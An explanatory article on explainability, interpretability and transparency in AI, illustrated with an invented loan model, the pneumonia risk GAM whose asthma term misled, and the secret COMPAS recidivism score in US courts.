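# Explainability, Interpretability and Transparency: Showing How AI Models Reach Decisions and What Data They Use

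## What the three words mean and what they are asked to show

Explainability, interpretability and transparency are three ways of finding out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system reached a decision and which data it used. People want to know this when a system's output determines something that affects them, such as whether a bank lends, a doctor orders more tests or a court grants bail. The research field that develops methods for this is usually called explainable AI, or XAI, and it has no agreed vocabulary. Zhong (2026), who proposes a common framework for the field's methods in *GFGE*, found contradictory definitions, and authors who use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms.

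### How a model gets from past cases to a new decision

Such a system is built around a model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that uses parameters to turn an input into a prediction. The parameters are numbers set from earlier data in a process called training.

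Take an invented lender that wants to predict repayment from three facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands of pounds, the share of that income that goes on debts, and years of credit history. The lender holds records of several thousand old loans, each marked as repaid or not. The model starts with arbitrary weights for the three facts and predicts the outcome of the old loans, mostly badly. The training procedure then shifts the weights a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the errors, and stops when the errors no longer fall. Suppose it ends here:

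score = −1 + (0.04 × income) − (3 × debt share) + (0.3 × years of history)

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone at 50% or above. An applicant who earns 30 thousand, spends half of it on debts and has one year of history scores −1 + 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.3 = −1. That gives a probability of about 27%, so the lender refuses the loan.

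Statisticians call this kind of model a logistic regression. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds its credit models this way and gives interpretability as a reason, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A neural network is a much larger model built from the same kind of weighted sums. It computes many sums at once, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and feeds the results into another layer of sums, and so on through the layers. The numbers it computes along the way for a given input are its activations. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next piece of text until it has written an answer. Commercial systems can have billions of weights.

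A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow, either because they are secret or because they are too complex. Gambhir and colleagues put proprietary models at the far end of their scale because the user has neither the function nor any knowledge of how its makers fitted it. Other models are too complex to follow even when their code and weights are public. Gambhir and colleagues compare this to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output is predictable in principle but not in practice. Disclosure therefore removes secrecy but leaves the model just as complex. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that one could always print every weight and activation of a neural network and call the printout an account of the decision, but nobody could use it for a problem of real size.

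### Definitions that pull against each other

The US government's definitions come from its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 26 January 2023, NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter on trustworthy systems, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), pairs each word with a question. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

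NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know it is an AI. This information ranges from design choices and training data to who decided to deploy the system, and when. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability concerns what an output means, given the purpose for which the designers built the system.

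NIST is revising the framework. According to the notice at the start of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those removals would not affect the three definitions. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording still applies.

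The reasoning behind NIST's split between "how" and "why" is clearest in a report written for the agency two years earlier, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). The report starts from research on how people take in numbers, and uses the example of a dashboard warning light, where the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. When a model refuses a rental application, the explanation is the model's coefficients, the applicant's values and a resulting probability below the cut-off, while the interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should build one. The explanation suits an engineer who has to repair the system, and the interpretation suits a person who has to decide what to do next.

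Machine-learning researchers commonly use the words almost the other way round. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to give a reason for a particular output after the fact. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues against relying on after-the-fact explanations in high-stakes decisions, makes a similar distinction. In her definitions, as Broniatowski quotes them, a model is interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that people can use it, while explainable machine learning adds a second model to explain a black box. So the lender's weight of 0.3 per year of credit history falls under explainability in NIST's usage and interpretability in Rudin's.

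Using these terms loosely matters. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on software that analyses tissue images, lists situations in which the distinctions become important, such as when a clinical or regulatory reviewer asks what a specific claim about a model means. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is harsher, arguing that loose terms let the field's defenders shift position when critics press them.

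Lipton had already criticized the word "interpretability" in 2016, calling it "not a monolithic concept". He splits it into two families. The first, transparency (a narrower sense than NIST's), concerns how the model works and contains three separate properties. A model has simulatability if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. The second family, post-hoc interpretation, covers anything useful that people can extract from a finished model without revealing how it works, such as a verbal justification or a set of similar past cases.

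A model can have some of these properties without the others. The lender's formula has all three, but if it had five thousand inputs, nobody could simulate it, although each weight would still have a meaning. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a sufficiently deep tree. Even a weight that looks easy to understand can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also receives facts such as old age or immune deficiency. Lipton adds that humans can explain themselves even though they have none of the three properties.

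Two papers from 2026 distinguish the terms differently again. For Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, interpretability is about a model's structure and explainability is about its scientific content. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant takes, because anyone can see how the constant affects the result. Explaining a model means relating its parts to existing scientific knowledge. Astronomers understand every parameter in the formulas they use for the density of dark-matter halos but cannot say why the curve has that shape, so the formulas are interpretable but not explained. On this view, a model cannot be explained without being interpretable, because one has to identify some behaviour of the model before relating it to anything. The disagreement with the rest of the field, which does offer explanations of black boxes, is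 partly about terminology, because Gambhir and colleagues count probing a model from outside as a modest degree of interpretation.

Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, say that interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability into the model. They focus on provenance, the record of where data and models came from: who collected the data and how, which cases they excluded, how they cleaned and labelled the rest, and which settings and code produced the model. They propose that engineers verify interpretability by checking that these records exist. In one test they took the saved records of a simple linear regression, repeated the steps in a spreadsheet and got the same line. The test works because a straight line is easy to interpret. Complete records of a billion-weight network would let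 an engineer with enough computing power rebuild it, but the copy would be as hard to interpret as the original. Such records are valuable, but they seem closer to transparency than to interpretability.

From here on, interpretability means how far a person can follow the model's own computation. Explainability means how far someone can give an understandable account of a model's decision, often by a separate method applied afterwards. Transparency means disclosing that an organisation uses a system, how its makers built it, what data they used and what the results were. The first two definitions follow common machine-learning usage, and the third is close to NIST's. An inherently interpretable model has a structure that a person can read as the reason for its output. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate procedure to account for a finished model's output.

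The main argument for this choice is that it separates seeing the reason by following the computation from receiving an account of the reason, which is a claim that may be wrong. NIST's phrase "representation of the mechanisms" covers both grades of evidence.

### One refusal, three questions

The applicant with the 27% score can ask the lender for transparency, which means being told whether a model made the decision, who built it, which old loans it was built from, and how often it is wrong about people like her. She can ask whether anybody could trace how her three facts led to the refusal, which depends on the model's interpretability. She can also ask for an explanation, meaning the reason she was refused, in words she can use.

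A lender can provide transparency, explainability or interpretability without the other two. Suppose it replaces the formula with a large neural network and publishes the code, the weights and a description of the old loans. This is about as transparent as a lender can be, but nobody can follow how the network handled her case. A second lender keeps its formula secret but writes to her that her credit history was too short, and that she would have got the loan with about four years and four months of it. She has a clear reason but cannot check it. A third lender uses a formula that its analysts can work through by hand, but sends her a letter with the single word "declined". The model is interpretable to the staff but not to her, which is why Broniatowski insists that designers ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?"

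American law regulates the second lender's letter more closely than the other two matters. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and "accurately describe the factors actually considered". European Union law contains a related right to an explanation. Transparency in the wider sense depends more on voluntary practice. In July 2026, NIST asked for comments on draft templates for the documents that developers publish about their systems, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

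### What an account covers, and whether it is true

The letter about the short history is a local explanation because it concerns one decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, such as the formula in which each extra year of history adds 0.3 to anyone's score. For a logistic regression, the global explanation is enough to work out every local one. For a neural network, often only local explanations are available, and an explanation that holds for one applicant may not hold for another.

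Local explanations take several forms. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as the four years and four months if only the applicant's history can change. A feature is an input the model uses, such as income, and feature attribution gives each one a number for its contribution to the output. For example, an average applicant who earns 40 thousand, spends 30% of it on debts and has eight years of history scores 2.1, which is 3.1 points more than this applicant. Her short history accounts for 2.1 points of the gap, her debts for 0.6 and her income for 0.4.

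These figures are faithful (they match what the model computed) because they come directly from the formula. Explanations of the neural network's decisions are not guaranteed to be faithful. Suppose the network relies heavily on postcode, and the lender explains its refusals with a surrogate, a simpler model that does not use postcodes. If people in her district earn little, the surrogate may well attribute the refusal to income. The letter would sound sensible and agree with the decision, but she could earn more, apply again and be refused again because of her postcode.

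An explanation of this sort is merely plausible. Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations fit any decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They call the others post-hoc rationalisations and warn that the person who receives one may have no way to tell. They accept such explanations in some cases, such as when a service robot has surprised its user. The robot can then give whichever explanation the user will most easily understand, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour. But people need the true reason to repair faults, predict how a critical system will behave or hold anyone to account. Developers often do not examine whether their system's explanations give the true reason. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* describes a system that produces a justification at each stage, but leaves the quality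 of those justifications for later work.

Language models make the problem worse because they produce fluent explanations. Many write out text, called written reasoning or chain of thought, while working towards an answer. This text reads like a record of the model's computation, but the computation consists of activations, which the text may not match. Researchers who look inside these models therefore search the activations for features in another sense of the word: patterns of internal activity that represent a concept.

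"Data" also covers two things. Input data are what the model receives about the case it is deciding, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and credit history, or the question and any accompanying documents given to a language model. Training data are the examples the model learned from. Errors in the two need different repairs. If the lender's file shows a debt that the applicant paid off long ago, correcting the file may reverse the decision. If the past loans used for training under-represent people with short credit histories who repaid, her file is correct, but the fault is in the model's weights and affects everyone like her.

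Most explanations cover only the input data. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model used its input from those that also cover how the model arose from its training data, and they find the second kind "largely forgotten" in the literature. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that mattered would show where the system went wrong in that image, but knowing what in the training data led to the mistake might show where it will happen again. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training examples an output came from or depended on. NIST recommends supporting it and keeping records of where the data came from, to aid transparency and accountability.

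Whether any of this helps the applicant depends on contestability, which is her ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation that serves this purpose. It must rest on claims that can be proved false, and there must be a way to dispute those claims and change the decision if they are proved false. "Your credit history is one year long" meets the first condition, but "Our system considered many factors" does not, even if it is true.

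The same four questions apply to each of the ten cases that follow, from a hospital's risk model to a chatbot's sources. Was the disclosure the computation itself, an account of it, or facts about the system? Was it faithful, and how did anyone check? Did it show the input data, the training data, or neither? Who could act on it? An engineer can retrain a model and a doctor can overrule one, but a refused applicant may have only a letter to go on.

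## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read

In the mid-1990s, a research project called Cost-Effective HealthCare tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. The models predicted each patient's probability of death. Doctors would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, with antibiotics and an instruction to call if they felt no better (Caruana 2017, lecture slides). If a model underestimated a patient's risk, that patient could be sent home and die.

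Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of formula the invented lender used. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A less accurate system, which produced rules people could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

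The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a model used to decide whom to admit would have counted asthma as a reason to send patients home, without the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that one fault, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they had no good way to find other faults like it. For instance, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the networks might have wrongly learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

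### One curve per feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used one of the project's datasets to build a model meant to be both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Each record had 46 features, including age, other illnesses, temperature, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray.

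The model is a generalized additive model, or GAM, a type that statisticians introduced in the 1980s. It replaces each weight of a logistic regression with a curve, so an extra year of age can add more at 80 than at 30. The version that Caruana and colleagues used also has a few terms for pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone, xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, and fⱼ is the curve that converts this value into points. Each fᵢⱼ is a grid, shown as a heat map, that gives points for a combination of two values. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest. Two separate curves cannot express this, so age and cancer need a grid. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 grids, and the training procedure picked the feature pairs for the grids from 1,035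 possible pairs.

Training starts with every curve flat at zero, so all patients get the baseline risk. The procedure then takes one feature, say age, and fits a very small decision tree to the current errors. If patients over 70 died more often than predicted, the tree slightly raises the age curve for them and slightly lowers it for younger patients. The procedure recalculates the errors, moves on to the next feature, and returns to age after the last one. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), the steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters, and training can take as many as ten thousand iterations. The procedure adds pairs of features last, choosing them by how much of the remaining error they explain.

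Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients, averaged the resulting curves, and used the spread between them to draw error bars. These bars are only a rough guide because, as *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) notes, nobody knows how most boosting algorithms behave as the data grow. Most recent studies use Microsoft's open-source version of the method, called the "explainable boosting machine", or EBM.

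Because trees split at thresholds, the curves move in steps. The age curve stays at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero near 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It also has a small jump at 67, which Caruana and colleagues tentatively attribute to retirement and related changes in health insurance.

### Adding up one patient, and editing the model

The example below uses an invented patient, an 82-year-old woman with asthma who breathes 40 times a minute and has a raised level of urea in her blood, which can be a sign of kidney damage. The baseline corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and the points for age come from the published curve. The other numbers are illustrative.

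| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Breathing rate 40 | +0.40 |
| Raised blood urea | +0.50 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| The other 51 terms | −0.10 |
| **Total** | **−1.40** |

The formula that converted the loan applicant's score turns −1.40 into a risk of about 20%. With the last row written out in full, this table is the whole computation, so it is a faithful explanation by construction. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, tested this by running SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method of feature attribution, on an EBM without pairs. SHAP recovered the model's own curves. In a model built with XGBoost, a popular program that adds up hundreds of decision trees, they found that some contributions depended on as many as eight features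 at once, so a single number per feature could mislead.

A doctor who sees −0.30 next to asthma can have the term deleted, which raises the patient's total to −1.10 and her predicted risk to 25%. Because every curve averages zero across the training patients, deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall. The doctor can also have the term redrawn, and a value of +0.30 would put the risk at 31%. Deleting the term treats asthma as irrelevant, which doctors know is wrong. But the right positive value has to come from medical judgement, because too few asthma patients in the records went without intensive care to estimate it. Either edit may leave some of the error in place, since wheezing and chronic lung disease overlap with asthma and have their own curves.

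The other curves revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, which exposed a gap in the training data. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and 91% had a recorded rate of zero, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal.

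Still, the asthma curve shows only that the risk score falls. A condition that protected people would produce the same drop, and only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could tell the difference. That person also needs access to the model before the hospital uses it, since patients who have been sent home never see its table and can't act on it.

### What the curves leave open

Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as cause and effect. The jump at 67 could come from retirement, another feature that changes at that age, something nobody recorded, or chance.

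The split of credit between related features is also unstable. As with the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example, a curve can change when someone adds or removes a correlated feature and retrains the model. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) train an EBM on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In their first model, sex was the fourth most important feature. They then searched for training settings that also reduced the gap between the shares of women and men whom the model put above $50,000. Sex fell to tenth place, and the AUC went from 0.929 to 0.928. They consider this a success for fairness, and it may be one, but the data also record who is a husband and who is a wife, so the model could still infer sex. The result also shows that two almost equally accurate models can give the same person different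 reasons, even when each explanation accurately describes its own model.

Size is a more practical problem. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, far too many for anyone to simulate in Lipton's sense. The researchers therefore sort the terms by how much each adds to a patient's risk and show the largest. For one patient with a 93% risk of readmission, the top four terms were the number of inpatient stays ever, in the last year, in the last six months and in the last three months. A doctor can use that list, but the four counts overlap, so the exact points for each probably mean little.

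### The price in accuracy

Rudin has argued most forcefully for using readable models in high-stakes decisions. That argument is much easier to accept if the models predict as well as black boxes, as they did on the pneumonia data. Logistic regression scored an AUC of 0.843, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) 0.846, boosted trees 0.849, the GAM 0.854 and the GAM with pairs 0.858. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the readable model is as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. In predicting readmission, the GAM with pairs and the boosted trees tied at 0.783.

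These are small differences on two datasets. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other common models on twenty tabular datasets, over 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Insurers are particularly interested in the question because they have to justify differences in premiums. Krúpová and colleagues compared ten models on car insurance claims from 2012 to 2021. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) used 163,212 Belgian motor policies in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*. The table compares their results with benchmark figures that Liyanage and Thayasivam report. A higher AUC is better, but the insurance measures are errors, so lower values are better.

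| Data | Linear model | EBM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease (AUC) | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.851 |
| Card fraud (AUC) | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Cost of car claims, Krúpová and colleagues (error) | 0.7364 | 0.7318 | 0.7332 |
| Number of car claims, Krúpová and colleagues (error) | 0.3339 | 0.3336 | 0.3338 |
| Number of car claims, Laub and colleagues (error) | 0.3803 | 0.3801 | 0.3798 |

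The EBM performs about as well as boosted trees in every row, but some of the rows are open to doubt. The first three come from the EBM software's own documentation, and when Liyanage and Thayasivam trained their own EBM on the heart data, it scored only 0.887, below the figure for logistic regression. The linear model of Krúpová and colleagues benefited from the EBM, since they built its categories from the EBM's curves. In insurance, even the linear models do nearly as well as the rest, probably because who has an accident in a given year is largely a matter of chance.

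Laub and colleagues also built a readable model, in which a small neural network produces each curve. They kept only seven single features and five pairs, so an actuary can inspect the whole model in twelve charts. They forced the predicted number of claims never to fall as a driver's claims record gets worse. The model's error was 0.3788, slightly lower than the 0.3795 of an unrestricted neural network. But an additive structure does not guarantee low error. A more basic model of the same family came last of the ten in Krúpová and colleagues' test on claim costs.

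Most of these studies use XGBoost or a similar program as the black box for comparison, and that standard is now out of date. The new leaders are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on many other tables. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard that rates 41 methods the way chess players are rated. On 98 classification datasets, the top model, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,405 points and a carefully tuned XGBoost has 1,109. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. By the same formula, Kumo-Tabular's 296-point lead means about 85%. The leaderboard has no EBM, but if EBMs perform about as well as XGBoost, choosing a readable model now means giving up some performance on many tables. The size of that loss depends on the data, so a hospital or insurer would have to measure it on its own records.

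The pneumonia test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and those with asthma had also gone to intensive care. A model that rates asthma patients as low-risk is therefore more accurate on the test, and a doctor who corrects it would probably lower its score. This is why Caruana insists that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, however good its AUC.

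### Why the method stops at tables

A GAM works on a table because each column, such as age, means the same thing in every row. In images, the pixel at a given position may show lung in one X-ray and shoulder in the next, so a curve for its brightness would be meaningless. An image's meaning depends on how thousands of pixels are arranged, which terms for one or two pixels at a time cannot capture. Text has the same problem, since "asthma" should count differently in "history of asthma" and "no history of asthma", and the words that change its meaning may be several sentences away.

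Developers can get round this by first turning the image or text into columns. The pneumonia data already contained X-ray findings such as "lung collapse", and the readmission data included summaries of doctors' notes. Readers can then see how the model uses the columns, but its curves won't show any mistakes made by the person or software that filled them in. Laub and colleagues propose giving an image or a text its own small network inside an additive model. An insurer could then see how much a photograph of a car added to the predicted claims, but not what in the photograph was responsible. Developers who want a language model with a readable structure have had to build it in other ways.

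## A secret score in criminal courts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a scoring system that American courts and parole boards use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Unlike the pneumonia model, which doctors could read and edit, COMPAS is hidden from defendants because the company that sells it, Northpointe (now called equivant), treats the calculation as a trade secret.

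Part of the method is public. Staff fill in a questionnaire of 137 items, partly from criminal records and partly from the defendant's answers. A sample form asks how often the defendant has barely enough money to get by and whether a parent ever went to jail, according to Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. The software turns groups of answers into subscales and combines these with two ages. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reprint the formula for violent crime from Northpointe's guide:

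violence score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (education and work × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is a weight, which may differ from term to term. Northpointe does not publish the weights or how it turns answers into subscales. The software compares the result with a local population and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

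The company equivant disputes critics' frequent claim that COMPAS predicts crime from 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the items record a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The violence score uses at most 26 of them.

### What Loomis could see

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. A risk score, shown to him as three bar charts, put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis suspected that the score counted his sex against him, but he could not show it because Northpointe, the company that developed the score, would not reveal how sex was weighed.

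In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS under conditions listed in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Judges may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not let the score alone determine whether the person can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning about the score's limitations, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

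The court therefore allowed the formula to remain secret, but required that its secrecy be disclosed. Northpointe has replied that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables and scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answer that this access does not extend to the person being scored. They also quote the law professor Brandon Garrett, who points out that the judge is supposed to decide how far to discount the score, but understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

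It is unclear how many courts and parole boards still use COMPAS at the end of 2026. Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) reports that New York's parole board was using a version called COMPAS Re-entry in May 2023, when a law professor criticised its secrecy in an op-ed. A low score does not guarantee release. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* reports that the Vera Institute of Justice looked at 168 hearing transcripts that year and found that most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores.

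Other states use different systems, sometimes with fewer limits. In Louisiana, a nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner lost his eligibility for parole because an algorithm rated him a "moderate risk", according to Webster (2025) in *An Algorithm Deemed This Nearly Blind 70-Year-Old Prisoner a “Moderate Risk”*. Michigan planned to start testing a new prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026. Its prison department expects predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate, but did not explain in its announcement how it got that figure, as Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*.

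### How outsiders blamed the wrong factor

In May 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published a test of COMPAS. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Shortly before publication, Northpointe had given ProPublica the outline of its formula but not the specific calculations, so the reporters took the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and checked them against arrests over the next two years.

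According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, 61% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend were arrested again. For violent crime, the figure was only 20%. COMPAS made mistakes about equally often for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white defendants. It more often wrongly marked white defendants as low risk.

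ProPublica also fitted a regression to see which facts were associated with a high score. This was a surrogate model, like the one the invented lender used to explain its neural network. Race had a large weight even after the reporters controlled for age and criminal history, which they took as further evidence of bias.

Rudin, Wang and Coker think the regression attributed an effect of age to race. ProPublica had sorted people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. To see how COMPAS scores depend on age, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, so little except age should have affected them. If the guide's formula were right, the lowest scores would form a straight line, but they formed a curve, falling by 0.056 points a year until about 33, by 0.033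 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

On this curve, a 26-year-old scores about 0.78 points more than a 44-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression put both in its middle age group and treated them as the same age. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants in the data and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within that middle group, their age would raise their scores, and the regression's estimate of the effect of race would include that increase.

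Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and trained models to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Adding race barely improved the predictions. For the general reoffending score, it lowered the typical error of boosted trees from 0.521 to 0.506. The researchers conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

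But their own reconstruction lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and it could not account for much of the remaining score. The missing items may well be correlated with race. The researchers were probably right about age, since Northpointe responded that the formula in its guide was "clearly informal" and that the guide was no place to discuss transformations of variables.

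The error rates differ regardless of which theory about the formula is correct. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, attributes ProPublica's conclusion to faulty statistics and finds no proof of racial bias. Rudin and colleagues show that a rule based only on age, which predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, also has a false-positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Such a gap can therefore arise even when race is not an input. Examining the formula can't settle whether courts should accept the gap, because that is a question about fairness.

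### Question 19

Glenn Rodríguez had been in a New York prison for 26 years, since he was sixteen, and had not broken a prison rule for a decade. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. An evaluator filling in his COMPAS form had wrongly ticked "yes" at question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The lawyer Rebecca Wexler tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

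Rodríguez could see the wrong answer on his form, but without the weights he could not tell whether it affected his score. So he compared forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except at question 19. Another man had his answer to that question changed from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1. These comparisons gave Rodríguez a counterfactual explanation of his own score.

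A prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. The board granted him parole in January 2017 with the old score still on file. Rudin and colleagues write that he could not demonstrate the effect of the error. Wexler gives a more detailed account, in which he did demonstrate it but nobody was obliged to correct the score.

Errors can also make scores too low. Using public criminal records and scores released by ProPublica, Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted armed robbery, who had the lowest possible violence score. According to Northpointe's guide, only the two age terms can lower a score, so his score suggests missing or mistaken inputs. To confirm that, they would have needed his completed questionnaire and the formula.

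Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff get 1% of answers wrong at random, a form with 130 questions has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. Only the answers that feed into a score can distort it, so the chance is 23% for the 26 items of the violence score. With three items it would be 3%. Mistakes can do serious harm even on a short public form. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before the trial.

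### Three rules that match COMPAS

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recommends using inherently interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box in every case, she argues, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. It may also rely on different features from the model, as ProPublica's regression probably did.

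Judges also need to combine a score with facts that it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they could see the points for each factor, they would know which facts the score already included.

Rudin and her co-authors used the Broward data to test whether a readable model could be as accurate as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

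share of people misclassified + 0.005 × number of rules

An extra rule therefore has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time from about 122 ready-made conditions. For each unfinished list, it calculates the best result that any continuation could reach. If that result is worse than that of the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. When no unfinished lists remain, the best complete list found is provably the best possible with those conditions on the training data.

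Angelino and colleagues ran the search ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. In seven of the ten runs, the result was this list or an equivalent one:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
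4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

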